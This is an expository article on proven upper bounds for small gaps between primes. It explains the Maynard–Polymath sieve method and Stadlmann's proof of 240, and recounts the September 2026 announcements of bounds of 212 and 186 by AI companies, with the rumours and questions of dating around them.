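# AI companies' bounds on gaps between primes after Stadlmann's record, September 2026

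## What a bound on prime gaps says and how one is proved

A prime gap is the difference between two consecutive primes. Primes thin out as numbers grow, and near a large number x the average gap is about log x (the natural logarithm), or roughly 230 around 10^100. Much smaller gaps keep occurring, and the twin prime conjecture, which is still unproved, says that a gap of 2 occurs infinitely often. Number theorists try to lower the proven upper bound on H1, the smallest prime gap that occurs infinitely often. In symbols, H1 is the lim inf of p(n+1) − p(n), where p(n) is the nth prime, and the twin prime conjecture is the statement H1 = 2.

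From 2014 until August 2026 the best bound was 246. Three proofs then lowered it within days. Stadlmann's *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026) reached 240; *A new bound for small gaps between primes*, by Charton, Hong and colleagues at the company Axiom Math, reached 212; and OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* reached 186. All three use a method whose main parts existed by 2014.

The bound H1 ≤ 186 means that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. It does not limit gaps in general, which can be arbitrarily large. For any m ≥ 2, if N is the product of all the primes up to m, then none of the numbers N + 2, N + 3, …, N + m is prime, because each shares a factor with N. Every gap after the one between 2 and 3 is even, so the bound implies that at least one of the 93 even numbers from 2 to 186 occurs infinitely often as a gap, but the proof does not identify which.

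### Admissible tuples

The method starts with k fixed integers, h1 to hk. For each n, it counts the primes among the shifted numbers n + h1, …, n + hk.

Some patterns, such as {0, 2, 4}, cannot have infinitely many shifts made up entirely of primes. The elements of {0, 2, 4} leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 on division by 3. These are all the possible remainders, so one of n, n + 2, n + 4 is always a multiple of 3, and the only shift made up entirely of primes is 3, 5, 7. The pattern {0, 2, 6} misses at least one remainder for every prime. Its elements are all even, so they miss remainder 1 on division by 2. On division by 3 they leave 0, 2 and 0, and again miss 1. Any larger prime has at least five possible remainders, and three numbers cannot leave them all. Shifts of {0, 2, 6} made up entirely of primes include 5, 7, 11; 11, 13, 17; and 17, 19, 23.

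A set of k distinct integers is an admissible k-tuple if, for every prime p, it misses at least one remainder modulo p. Goldston, Pintz and Yildirim point out in *Primes in Tuples I* that only the primes up to k need testing, because k numbers can occupy at most k remainders. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that every admissible tuple has infinitely many shifts in which all the entries are prime. Nobody has proved any case with k larger than 1.

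The bounds on H1 come from a much weaker statement, that every admissible k-tuple has infinitely many shifts containing at least two primes. This statement is called DHL[k,2], after Dickson, Hardy and Littlewood. If it holds for some k, then infinitely many shifts of any admissible k-tuple contain two primes no further apart than the tuple's diameter, which is the distance from its smallest to its largest element. H1 is therefore at most that diameter, and the narrowest tuple available gives the best bound.

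A bound therefore requires both a proof of DHL[k,2] for a small k and a narrow admissible k-tuple. The table below covers the three new proofs and the two bounds before them, which come from Maynard's *Small gaps between primes* (2013) and *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes* (2014) by Polymath, an open online collaboration.

| k for which DHL[k,2] holds | Diameter of the admissible k-tuple | Proof |
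|---|---|---|
| 105 | 600 | Maynard |
| 50 | 246 | Polymath |
| 49 | 240 | Stadlmann |
| 45 | 212 | Charton and colleagues |
| 40 | 186 | OpenAI |

The second column is easy to establish compared with the first. OpenAI's 40-element set begins 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 and ends 180, 182, 186, and one can confirm that it is admissible by testing the twelve primes from 2 to 37. For example, all its elements are even, and none leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. The narrowest diameter grows roughly like k log k, according to Polymath8's project log *Bounded gaps between primes*, so lowering k by one reduces the diameter by only a few units. Lowering k from 50 to 49 gave a bound of 240, which Stadlmann describes as the smallest improvement possible.

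### The weighted average

To prove DHL[k,2], fix an admissible tuple and a large number x, and let n run from x to 2x. Write P(n) for the number of primes among n + h1, …, n + hk. Give every n a non-negative number w(n), its sieve weight, and consider the sum

S = Σ w(n) · (P(n) − 1).

If S is positive, at least one of its terms is positive. Since w(n) is never negative, P(n) − 1 > 0 for that term, and since P(n) is a whole number, it is at least 2. So some shift between x and 2x contains at least two primes. If S is positive for every large x, there are infinitely many such shifts, which is DHL[k,2].

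Equal weights do not work. A number near x is prime with frequency about 1/log x, so the plain average of P(n) is about k/log x. For k = 40 and x = 10^100 this is 0.17, and it tends to zero as x grows. The weights have to favour those n whose shifts include unusually many primes, but they must also leave a sum that can be evaluated. The ideal weight would be 1 when all the shifted numbers are prime and 0 otherwise, but evaluating S would then require already knowing what the proof is meant to establish.

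Sums over divisors provide one. The Möbius function μ(d) is 1 if d is a product of an even number of distinct primes, −1 if the number is odd, and 0 if a square larger than 1 divides d. For a number m, the sum adds μ(d) over the divisors d of m, with each term multiplied by a smooth factor that falls to zero as d approaches a cutoff R. If m is a prime larger than R, only d = 1 contributes, so nothing cancels it. If m has several small prime factors, the positive and negative terms largely cancel. Polymath describe such a sum as a smoothed-out indicator of numbers that are almost prime.

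Maynard's version uses one divisor for each entry of the tuple:

w(n) = ( Σ λ(d1, …, dk) )², summed over all d1 dividing n + h1, …, dk dividing n + hk.

The square ensures that no weight is negative. The coefficient λ is essentially μ(d1)···μ(dk) times a function F of k variables, evaluated at the relative sizes t1 = log d1 / log R, …, tk = log dk / log R. The support of F is the region where it may be non-zero. In Maynard's proof, this is the simplex t1 + … + tk ≤ 1, which means that the product d1···dk is at most R.

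The proof uses admissibility to handle the small primes. Let W be the product of all primes up to a very slowly growing limit, usually log log log x. The sum S runs only over n in one remainder class modulo W, chosen so that no n + hi is divisible by any of these primes. Such a class exists because the tuple misses a remainder modulo each of them.

### Moduli, and why primes must be evenly spread

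To evaluate S, one multiplies out the square, which turns each weight into a sum over pairs of divisor lists. For the tuple {0, 2, 6}, for example, the first list in a pair might contain the divisors 7 of n and 11 of n + 2, and the second the divisor 13 of n. The corresponding term is present only when n is a multiple of both 7 and 13 and n + 2 is a multiple of 11. By the Chinese remainder theorem, these conditions hold exactly when n leaves remainder 273 on division by 1001. Counting how often n + 6 is prime for such n is therefore the same as counting primes that leave remainder 279 on division by 1001.

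The number 1001 is the modulus of the term. Every pair of divisor lists has a modulus, which can be as large as R² because each list has a product of at most R. The part of S that adds up the weights alone requires only a count of the integers in each class. For a modulus q, that count is x/q with an error of at most 1, which causes no difficulty as long as the moduli stay well below x. The part that counts primes is harder. Of the remainders modulo 1001, 720 share no prime factor with 1001, and each of these classes should contain about 1/720 of the primes. The proof requires this estimate to be accurate enough, for enough moduli, that the accumulated errors stay smaller than the main term.

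A theorem of this kind is an equidistribution estimate, and the classical one is the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, let π(x; q, a) be the number of those that leave remainder a on division by q, and let φ(q) be the number of remainders coprime to q. For every θ below 1/2 and every A, however large,

Σ max |π(x; q, a) − π(x)/φ(q)| ≤ C · x/(log x)^A,

where the sum runs over all q up to x^θ, the maximum is over remainders a coprime to q, and the constant C depends only on θ and A. There are about x/log x primes in all. The combined worst-case errors over all moduli up to x^θ are thus smaller than the total number of primes by any power of log x one cares to name. A few moduli may still behave badly. The sieve sums over moduli anyway, so control on average is enough.

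The exponent θ is called the level of distribution. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem gives level 1/2, meaning that every θ below 1/2 is allowed, and Elliott and Halberstam conjectured that every θ below 1 is allowed. Goldston and colleagues remark that even the generalised Riemann hypothesis does not help to get past 1/2. Since the moduli reach R², level θ permits R up to just under x^(θ/2), which means just under x^(1/4) with Bombieri–Vinogradov.

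### The variational ratio and the support

Once the errors are under control, two integrals decide the matter. Let I be the integral of F² over the support. For each i, let Ji be what results from integrating F over its ith variable, squaring, and integrating over the remaining k − 1 variables. (The ith variable has a special role because a prime n + hi has no divisor below the cutoff except 1.) The weighted average number of primes in a shift then tends to

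(θ/2) · (J1 + … + Jk) / I.

Two primes follow once this exceeds 1. The quotient of integrals is called the variational ratio, and it must exceed 4 when θ is just under 1/2. Some papers measure divisors against x instead of R, which rescales the integrals and changes the threshold from 4 to 1.

The number theory now enters only through the threshold 4, and the remaining calculus problem is to find a function F, in as few variables as possible, whose ratio is above 4. A constant F on the simplex gives 2k/(k + 1), which is less than 2 for every k. Symmetric polynomials can do better. If F is a linear combination of finitely many of them, both integrals in the ratio are quadratic in the coefficients, and the best ratio is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix problem that a computer can solve. Finding one explicit polynomial with a ratio above 4, checked in exact arithmetic, is enough to prove DHL[k,2]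 for that k, even if it is not the best F.

How small k can be depends on the support of F. Any F supported on a region is also supported on every larger region, so enlarging the support can raise the best attainable ratio but never lower it, and a higher ratio allows a smaller k. But each modulus comes from a pair of points of the support, one for each copy of the sum in the square, so a larger region produces larger moduli, and Bombieri–Vinogradov does not apply to moduli past x^(1/2). Charton and colleagues see every improvement of the bound on H1 as a more efficient way to handle this trade-off.

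Beyond x^(1/2), equidistribution estimates are known for some moduli, chiefly smooth ones. A number is y-smooth if all its prime factors are below y. Smooth numbers are useful because they have divisors near almost any size. For example, 30,030 = 2·3·5·7·11·13 has the divisors 195 and 210 near 200, whereas 30,026 = 2·15,013 has no divisors between 2 and 15,013. In general, if the prime factors of a y-smooth number are multiplied together one at a time, each step enlarges the product by a factor of less than y, so some product lies within a factor y of any target up to the number itself. Proofs of equidistribution beyond x^(1/2) split a modulus q into factors r and s whose sizes suit the sequence under study, and smoothness ensures that such factors exist. The simplest way to guarantee smooth moduli is to forbid large values of every ti, but this cuts the corners off the support of F, where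 a good F would otherwise extend.

### From 70,000,000 to 246

The method goes back to Goldston and colleagues, whose weights predate Maynard's and depend only on the product d = d1···dk. Their advance was to use coefficients μ(d)(log R/d)^(k+ℓ), designed for tuples whose entries have at most k + ℓ prime factors in total, rather than for tuples in which every entry is prime. For large k, this made the weights twice as good at finding primes as taking ℓ = 0. They proved that gaps smaller than any fixed fraction of the average gap occur infinitely often. They also proved that any level of distribution above 1/2 would make H1 finite, and that the full Elliott–Halberstam conjecture would give H1 ≤ 16. In terms of the variational ratio, their weights correspond to functions F of the sum t1 + … + tk alone, and Polymath recall Soundararajan's result that the ratio for such functions can never exceed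 4. Proving bounded gaps with the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem requires a ratio strictly greater than 4, so these weights fall just short. Goldston and colleagues wrote that they appeared to be "within a hair's breadth" of bounded gaps.

*Bounded gaps between primes* (Zhang 2014), made public in May 2013, proved the first finite bound on H1 by strengthening what was known about the equidistribution of primes. Divisors with a large prime factor contribute little to the main terms, so Zhang dropped them from the weight. The remaining moduli are smooth, and for smooth moduli Zhang proved equidistribution slightly past the barrier, up to x^(1/2 + 1/584). This gave DHL[k,2] for k = 3,500,000. For the tuple, Zhang took 3,500,000 primes, all larger than 3,500,000. Such a set is admissible because none of its elements is divisible by a prime up to k, so remainder 0 is always free. There are enough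 of these primes below 70,000,000, hence H1 ≤ 70,000,000. Zhang did not try to find the best bound.

Others began lowering Zhang's bound at once. According to Polymath8's log, Lewko reduced it to 63,374,611 a week later with the same k, just by choosing a better tuple. By 23 June k was down to 1,466 and the bound to 12,006. The first phase of the project, Polymath8a, reworked every part of Zhang's proof, and *New equidistribution estimates of Zhang type* (Polymath, 2014) raised the exponent for smooth moduli to 1/2 + 7/300, about 0.523. This gave H1 ≤ 4,680 with k = 632, as *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes* (2014) records.

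In November 2013 Maynard changed the weight instead. He let F depend on each divisor separately, which removes the upper limit of 4 on the ratio. The best ratio then grows without bound, roughly like log k, so Bombieri–Vinogradov is sufficient. Any positive level of distribution would also be sufficient if k is large enough. Maynard found a polynomial with ratio above 4 at k = 105 and so proved H1 ≤ 600 without any of Zhang's estimates. Tao independently found much the same argument at about the same time.

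The second phase, Polymath8b, improved this sieve as far as the collaboration could. Heavier computation on Maynard's simplex lowered k to 54, which gives a bound of 270 and is close to the smallest k the simplex allows. Polymath proved that the ratio on the simplex is at most k/(k − 1) · log k. At k = 50 this is 3.992, so no function F can reach 4 there, and reaching k = 50 required a larger support.

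The enlargement is possible because the part of S without primes allows moduli almost up to x, and only the part with primes has to stay below x^(1/2). The product of the divisors can therefore run up to R^(1+ε), a little beyond the old limit. For a given shift n + hi, the divisor sum inside the weight splits into a piece A, in which the divisors of the other entries multiply to less than R^(1−ε), and a remainder B. In its square, A² + 2AB + B², the last term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a valid lower bound for the count of primes. In the remaining terms no modulus exceeds R^(1−ε) times R^(1+ε), which is R² as before, and Bombieri–Vinogradov covers that range. The integrals Ji now cover a slightly smaller region, but at k = 50 with ε = 1/25 the gain outweighs this loss. The ratio exceeds 4.0043, and H1 ≤ 246 follows. In *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, Chen,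 Hariharan and colleagues prepare the proofs of 600 and 246 for checking by computer and treat them as one argument, with ε = 0 for 600 and ε = 1/25 for 246.

Stronger equidistribution results would allow the same sieve to prove much smaller bounds, but not the twin prime conjecture. Assuming a generalised form of the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, Polymath proved that H1 ≤ 6. They also showed that sieve arguments alone cannot improve on 6 because of the parity problem, which is that a sieve by itself cannot distinguish numbers with an even number of prime factors from those with an odd number.

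Oddly, Zhang's line of work contributes nothing to the bound of 246. An estimate reaching x^0.523 lowers the threshold for the ratio from 4 to about 3.82, but in the form Polymath8b used, the estimate for smooth moduli required every divisor to stay below about x^0.039, whereas Bombieri–Vinogradov allows x^0.25. Stadlmann explains that the gain outweighs the loss for clusters of three or more primes, where k runs into the thousands and beyond, but not for pairs. The project's retrospective, *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), calls the combination "quite difficult" for H1. It adds that going below 246 seemed to require enormous computation, and by early May 2014 the participants had stopped to write up their results. Stadlmann got past 246 by building a support that draws on both kinds of estimate instead of choosing between them, and the proofs of 212 and 186 use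 their own forms of this approach.

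## Who announced which bound, and when

Stadlmann posted her proof of a bound of 240 on 31 August 2026. Axiom Math announced its bound on the morning of 3 September, and OpenAI announced its own some hours later.

| Made public | Author or company | Bound | k | Form of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2026 | Stadlmann | 240 | 49 | Preprint on arXiv |
| 3 September, morning | Axiom Math (Charton and colleagues) | 212 | 45 | Draft paper on the company's website |
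| 3 September, some hours later | OpenAI | 186 | 40 | Paper on the company's website, with code on GitHub |

These are publication dates. Stadlmann and OpenAI had both been working on the problem before then, and each seems to have known something about the other's result before it was public.

### The August rumour

On 22 August, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that an AI company had "significantly" lowered the bound on prime gaps. The company was allegedly holding back the result until the best time for its marketing, perhaps the release of a new model. TheHigherGeometer gave Polymath's 246 as the previous bound but did not name the company or give the new bound.

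Late on 2 September, the night before the announcements, theHigherGeometer returned to the subject and more or less connected it with OpenAI. The user repeated hearsay that OpenAI's team had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions, a success rate of 2 per cent, and contrasted this with an imagined announcement that a new model had simply been shown the prime gaps problem and made huge progress.

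OpenAI very probably had some improvement on 246 by 22 August, though perhaps not yet 186. A rumour is poor evidence by itself, but this one is timestamped twelve days before OpenAI launched a new model and released a large improvement the same day, and coincidence is hard to believe. The allegation about marketing is weaker, because a company that wanted publicity would have waited for the launch, but so might one that was still checking and writing up a proof.

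### Stadlmann's preprint and its timing

Stadlmann's preprint dates from 31 August, though some readers date it to 1 September. Its identifier on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post papers before journal publication, gives the month as August. Two Chinese news reports also give 31 August: 梦晨's *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (2026), written for the technology outlet QbitAI, and 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼* (2026). The later date probably arose because arXiv releases new papers at 8 p.m. US Eastern time, when it is already the next day in Europe.

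In the preprint, Stadlmann says she believes her method could improve on 240, but "due to limited resources and limited time" she presents a modest improvement as a proof of concept. Some readers took this as a sign that she knew an AI result was coming.

The phrase does not prove it. Stadlmann does not mention AI, and she gives a more ordinary reason in the same introduction. To find a suitable function F, her program has to fill a large matrix with exact integrals over a complicated region in 49 dimensions. Even with polynomials of degree at most 21, this can take days and a great deal of memory. Polymath had gone up to degree 27 on a simpler region, but Stadlmann found that impractical on hers. This explains the limited resources and some of the limited time. It does not fully explain why she published then instead of running the computation longer or finding a bigger machine.

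梦晨, citing Wikipedia, reports that Stadlmann had a first proof several months earlier and was trying to strengthen it. According to this account, she posted what she had when she heard that OpenAI was about to publish on the same problem, and said that she could not compete with a company's computing power. The account comes from an encyclopedia article retold by a news site, not from Stadlmann directly, and 梦晨 gets other facts about these days wrong. Still, it fits both the rumour of 22 August and Stadlmann's preprint, which says that her method can be pushed further. On 3 September theHigherGeometer independently guessed at the same explanation, suggesting that the improvement was small because the technique was new and perhaps because the rumour had put pressure on her.

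If the account is true, Stadlmann had reached a bound of 240 when she heard the news, and might have lowered it further with a few more months. 梦晨 reports that Stadlmann worked on the problem for two years and used no AI tools for the mathematics, the code or the writing.

### The date on OpenAI's paper

The human result appeared before the AI result, which is the order Mackenzie (2026) gives in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*. The order of discovery is less clear, because OpenAI's paper is dated 30 August 2026, one day before Stadlmann's preprint.

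The date printed on a paper is weaker evidence than the date of a public posting. Authors type the printed date, they can leave it unchanged while they revise the text, and nobody outside can check it. When a paper is posted on arXiv, a third party records the date, and anyone can read the proof from then on. By that standard, the earliest date for the bound of 186 is 3 September. The rumour makes it likely that OpenAI had a result in August, but no proof was public then.

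The 30 August date on OpenAI's text is also puzzling, because the introduction describes Stadlmann's proof of 240 as "independent concurrent work" and her proof was not yet public. Either OpenAI added the sentence later without changing the date, or it knew of her result, including the number, before she posted it. The reference list gives her preprint as "Forthcoming", which favours the second explanation. So news may have travelled in both directions in late August, though it is unclear how OpenAI could have heard.

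The word "independent" refers only to this preprint. But the proof of 186 relies on earlier work by Stadlmann, a 2025 paper on primes in arithmetic progressions, which OpenAI cites in the abstract.

### The announcements of 3 September

新智元 reports that Axiom announced a bound of 212 on the morning of September 3, 2026, and credited its AI system, AxiomProver. Axiom's paper is headed "Preliminary Draft: September 3, 2026" and lists nine authors. In it, Charton and colleagues present the bound as an optimisation of Stadlmann's method, so they had about three days to produce it if they started from the public preprint.

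OpenAI's proof of 186 appeared a few hours later. According to 新智元, Tony Feng, a mathematician at Berkeley, then told the Axiom team that their claim of a world record might no longer be accurate, since OpenAI had just put a proof of 186 on GitHub. This suggests that Axiom announced first, because Feng was correcting a claim it had already made. By 20:52 UTC, early afternoon in California, theHigherGeometer was discussing both bounds.

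OpenAI released the paper with a computer-readable version of part of the proof, a program that checks the numerical bounds, and an abridged record of the model's reasoning. The company also mentioned the work in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The main text has one sentence on it, about "two further results on the gaps between prime numbers", and the number 186 is in a footnote. OpenAI gave only a limited set of organisations access to Astra that day and promised wider access over the following days.

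Both companies compared their bounds with Stadlmann's 240. OpenAI's footnote goes from 246 to 240 and then to its own 186 without mentioning Axiom's 212, and Charton and colleagues do not mention 186 in their introduction. Each text reads as though it was finished before the other appeared. OpenAI presented its bound as part of a model launch, and the date on its paper suggests that most of the material was ready by the time of Axiom's announcement, though that announcement may have hurried OpenAI into publishing.

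新智元 quotes Ken Ono, who wrote the Axiom paper with eight others, as calling 3 September the craziest day in the history of number theory. Romyar Sharifi prompted Astra to produce *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript dated 4 September. *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (Song and Yue, 2026), submitted to a preprint archive the same day, proves a bound of 236 and compares it with Stadlmann's 240.

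### A possible third company

Terence Tao, who started the Polymath project on prime gaps in 2013, criticised the companies' race in a post on 3 September that apparently referred to three of them. theHigherGeometer read the post that day but could not identify the third company. Forum users guessed from social media activity that it was Anthropic.

梦晨 goes further, writing that Claude Opus 5.1 had brought the bound to 260. That would not be a record, since Polymath proved a stronger bound, 246, in 2014. The same sentence gives Axiom's bound as 220, but Axiom's own paper gives 212. The 260 may be a misprint for a smaller number, but there is no known Anthropic paper to check it against. Anthropic may well have had a result, but only two company bounds from those days, 212 and 186, have a published proof.

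### OpenAI's other result, on long gaps

The second result that OpenAI released with Astra, *Improved Long Gaps Between Primes*, is about how large gaps between primes can get, whereas a bound on H1 concerns small gaps that keep recurring.

Let G(X) be the largest gap between consecutive primes up to X. If N is the product of the primes up to m, then the numbers from N + 2 to N + m are all composite. But N is roughly e^m, so this run has length about log N, which is only the average gap near N. Westzynthius proved that G(X) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log X, and since then the question has been how much faster than log X it grows.

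Here log₂ X means log log X, log₃ X means log log log X, and so on. Each expression in the table is a lower bound for G(X), up to a constant factor, once X is large enough.

| Proof | Lower bound for G(X) |
|---|---|
| Rankin | log X · log₂ X · log₄ X / (log₃ X)² |
| Ford, Green, Konyagin, Maynard and Tao | log X · log₂ X · log₄ X / log₃ X |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model | log X · log₂ X / log₄ X |
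| GPT-6 Astra | log X · (log₂ X)² · log₄ X / (log₃ X)² |

Paul Erdős offered $10,000 for a proof that the constant in Rankin's bound could be as large as one likes. Maynard proved this, as did Ford, Green, Konyagin and Tao independently. The five then worked together to remove one factor of log₃ X from the denominator. Their joint bound, like Rankin's, had only the first power of log₂ X, the fastest-growing of the repeated logarithms in these formulas, whereas Astra's has the square. The log₂ X term is presumably the one that OpenAI described at the launch as unchanged for more than 80 years.

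Both proofs make a long run of composite numbers by choosing a remainder for each small prime p and crossing out every position in the run that leaves that remainder when divided by p. The Chinese remainder theorem then gives a starting point for the run that makes every crossed-out position a multiple of its prime. Astra's proof handles the remaining positions by shifting the run in steps that keep the crossed-out positions divisible by their primes.

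It gives each possible starting point a non-negative weight, the square of a sum over divisors, much as the proofs of bounded gaps do. In those proofs, the weighted average number of primes must exceed 1. For long gaps, the weighted average number of leftover positions without a prime factor from a chosen range must be less than 1. Some starting point then has no such leftover positions, so all its positions are composite.

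Neither result implies anything about the other, since longer record gaps are compatible with any value of H1. But the two are easy to confuse, especially as GPT-5.6 Sol's bound had also made news, with Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* presenting it as an AI record on prime gaps. In 新智元's article on the bound of 186, the link to the model's reasoning leads to the file on long gaps.

The confusion matters most for the computer checks. OpenAI published a complete proof of the long-gaps theorem in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program can check every step, but the Lean proof of the 186 bound assumes some of its ingredients without proving them.

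## Stadlmann's proof of 240

Stadlmann's proof combines a theorem about primes with a new support for the sieve weight. Stadlmann proved the theorem in the 2023 paper *On primes in arithmetic progressions and bounded gaps between many primes*, which *Advances in Mathematics* published in 2025. The theorem shows that primes are evenly spread over smooth moduli up to x^0.525, where the previous limit was about x^0.5233. The August 2026 preprint introduces the new support, which lets estimates of this kind lower the bound on H1 again.

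### Reaching x^0.525

Stadlmann's 2025 theorem gives an equidistribution estimate for squarefree moduli whose prime factors are all below x^δ. The moduli can go up to x^θ for any θ below 1/2 + 1/40, provided δ is small enough for that θ. The theorem uses the same remainder a for every modulus, whereas Bombieri–Vinogradov allows the worst remainder for each one. The sieve needs remainders that vary with the modulus, but this can be handled by averaging over many choices of a.

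Proofs of such estimates begin with the Heath-Brown identity, which turns a sum over primes into sums over products n1·n2···nj, in which each factor has a fixed approximate size and the sizes multiply to about x. Polymath could handle a product if three of its longer factors multiplied to at least x^0.9, or if some group of factors had a combined size between x^0.4 and x^0.6. At the level 1/2 + 7/300, every product meets one of these conditions. A product of five factors of size x^0.2 only just meets the second, since two of the factors multiply to x^0.4 and three to x^0.6. Polymath's estimates do not cover this product at any higher level.

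Stadlmann therefore set out to improve the estimate for a group of factors with combined size N near x^0.4. Write the level as 1/2 + 2ω. The problem reduces to bounding a sum of the form

Σ over d of | Σ over n and y of e(By/(n + Cd)) |,

where B and C are constants, n is about N, y is about Y = x^(8ω), and d is about Δ. Each term is a point on the unit circle, at an angle that depends on the fraction By/(n + Cd) computed modulo md. If the points are well scattered they largely cancel, and the proof has to show that they do.

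The usual tool is the q-van der Corput method. It sorts the terms into groups in which the part of the angle that depends on d is constant, so that only the modulus m remains. Squaring the sum over a group gives a sum over pairs of terms. Matching pairs, in which the two terms are the same, cannot cancel. For the other pairs, Deligne's work on the Riemann hypothesis over finite fields gives strong cancellation, and the bound improves as m gets smaller. A larger d makes m smaller, but it also makes the groups smaller, so matching pairs make up a larger share of the total.

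Polymath sorted the terms by the remainder of n modulo d and treated each y separately, which limits d to about N/Y². Stadlmann sorts them by the remainder of y/n modulo d, so terms with different values of y fall into the same group. Matching pairs then matter less, and d can be as large as N/Y. For ω = 1/80 and N = x^0.4, this raises the limit on d from x^0.2 to x^0.3 and cuts m from about x^0.5 to x^0.4.

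With this change the estimate holds for N above x^(1/4 + 12ω). Setting N = x^0.4 gives 12ω = 0.15, so ω = 1/80 and the level is 0.525. Polymath's estimate held for N above x^((4 + 240ω)/17), which gives ω = 7/600 and a level of 0.5233.

These levels are limits as δ tends to 0. For a fixed δ, Stadlmann requires 240ω + 80δ < 3, so a larger smoothness threshold lowers the level. OpenAI's proof of 186 uses this condition and two older ones from Polymath, which give lower levels but place weaker requirements on the modulus. All three can be stated in terms of dense divisibility. A number is densely divisible if, for any target up to its own size, it has a divisor at most a factor x^δ below the target. Smooth numbers have this property, and so do some numbers with larger prime factors. A number is doubly densely divisible if one can also choose the divisor so that it is itself densely divisible,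 or so that its cofactor is. Higher versions are defined similarly.

| Condition as δ tends to 0 | Largest ω | Level 1/2 + 2ω | Dense divisibility | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108ω < 1 | 1/108 | 0.5185 | Single | Polymath |
| 280ω < 3 | 3/280 | 0.5214 | Double | Polymath |
| 600ω < 7 | 7/600 | 0.5233 | Quadruple | Polymath |
| 240ω < 3 | 1/80 | 0.5250 | Triple | Stadlmann |

Stadlmann states her theorem for smooth moduli but notes that the proof would also work for triply densely divisible ones. That version would reach larger moduli than Polymath's best estimate, under a weaker divisibility condition.

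At the time, the gain did not improve the bound on H1, but it lowered the width within which three primes are known to occur infinitely often from 398,130 to 396,504.

### A substitute for the primes

In the same paper, Stadlmann slightly exceeds 0.525 by using a prime minorant, a function ρ that is at most 1 on primes and at most 0 on all other numbers. If the values of ρ at the entries of a shifted tuple add up to more than 1, at least two of the entries are prime. The sieve can therefore sum ρ instead of counting primes, as long as the sum retains most of the prime count.

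Above 0.525, products of five factors near x^0.2 are again the obstacle. Stadlmann removes some of them using Harman's sieve, which Baker and Irving had already applied to clusters of primes. Her ρ is 1 on primes, negative on certain products of five primes that are each at least x^0.19038, and 0 elsewhere. Its total is at most 2 parts in 100,000 lower than that of the primes, and its level of distribution is 0.5253. Going further would sharply increase the loss, because once ω passes 1/79 the method also has to discard many products of three primes.

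### A limit on the large divisors together

Where Polymath8b's use of smooth moduli kept every divisor below about x^0.039, Stadlmann allows much larger divisors but limits their combined size.

Her definition measures divisors against x, so ti = log di / log x. In these units the Bombieri–Vinogradov simplex is t1 + … + tk ≤ 1/4, and the variational ratio has to exceed 1. The support is a union of bands. Band j contains the points with

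A(j−1) + ε ≤ t1 + … + tk < A(j) + ε

that also satisfy a condition on their large coordinates, meaning those above a threshold δ. If a point has m large coordinates, their sum must be at most B(j, m). The numbers A thus limit the total size band by band, and the numbers B separately limit how much of it the large coordinates can carry.

The limit B(j, m) may grow with m, but by at most δ at each step. Removing a large coordinate from a point lowers the sum by more than δ and the limit by at most δ, so the remaining large coordinates still satisfy their condition. Stadlmann needs this because some divisors disappear when the sieve counts primes. If n + hi is prime, for example, its divisor must be 1.

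### Splitting a modulus

Each modulus combines the divisors from two points of the support. A large coordinate gives a divisor above x^δ, which could be a single prime, so the proof treats it as a rough factor that cannot be split. The small coordinates together give an x^δ-smooth factor. Charton and colleagues compare it to small change, because its primes can supply whatever amount a divisor is missing.

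Here is a small example. Suppose the smoothness threshold is 10, the modulus is

4,475,310 = 101 · 211 · 2 · 3 · 5 · 7,

and the proof needs a divisor between 1,000 and 10,000. The rough factors 101 and 211 are both too small, and their product, 21,311, is too large. But multiplying 101 by the small primes one at a time gives 202, then 606, then 3,030, which is in the required range. No step can jump over the range, because each one multiplies by less than 10. The rest of the modulus is 211 · 7 = 1,477.

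If the modulus were 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 21,313, where 21,313 is prime, it would have no divisor strictly between 210 and 21,313, despite its small prime factors. The support therefore has to limit the rough factors.

The general rule works in the same way. Suppose the modulus is about x^(1/2) or larger, and the proof needs a divisor between x^a and x^b, with b − a at least δ. Such a divisor exists if the rough factors can be divided into two groups, one with product at most x^b and the other with product at most x^(1/2 − a). To construct it, one multiplies the first group by small primes until the product reaches x^a. There are enough small primes because the second group's product is at most x^(1/2 − a), so the rest of the modulus is at least x^a. Stadlmann proves similar rules for the estimates that need two or three divisors at once.

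These rules would be of little use with the equidistribution theorems as published, since a modulus with large rough factors may be neither smooth nor densely divisible. Stadlmann therefore checked which divisors the proofs of Polymath, of Baker and Irving, and of her own 2025 theorem actually use. Her 2025 argument, for instance, uses a divisor r of the modulus q, a divisor u of q/r and a divisor of r, each in a particular range. The rest of q can factor in any way. In some of the other proofs, she replaces an exponential sum bound with a simpler one that needs no further divisor. The original proofs run to more than 50 pages, and she writes out only the changes, to be read alongside the originals.

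### The choice that gives k = 49

A single band is enough for the bound of 240. Stadlmann takes δ = 0.028, ε = 0.0075 and A = 0.253, and requires the large coordinates to sum to at most 0.15 if there are one or two of them and at most 0.17 if there are more. A single divisor can therefore be as large as x^0.15.

In the same units, Polymath's support for 246 allowed a total of up to 0.26, and the part of the sum that counts primes used a total of up to 0.24 for the other k − 1 coordinates. Stadlmann's figures are 0.2605 and 0.2455. The exponent of the largest moduli is the sum of the two figures, so hers reach x^0.506, compared with x^0.5 for Polymath. To allow these larger moduli, she excludes the corners of the simplex, where one or a few coordinates make up most of the total. These corners are a small part of the region, because the 49 coordinates total at most 0.2605 and so average at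 most about 0.005.

One can check by hand that every modulus splits as required. The exponents of a modulus's rough factors add up to at most 0.17 + 0.17 = 0.34. In all but one of the conditions, a single group has room for more than 0.34, so it can hold all the rough factors.

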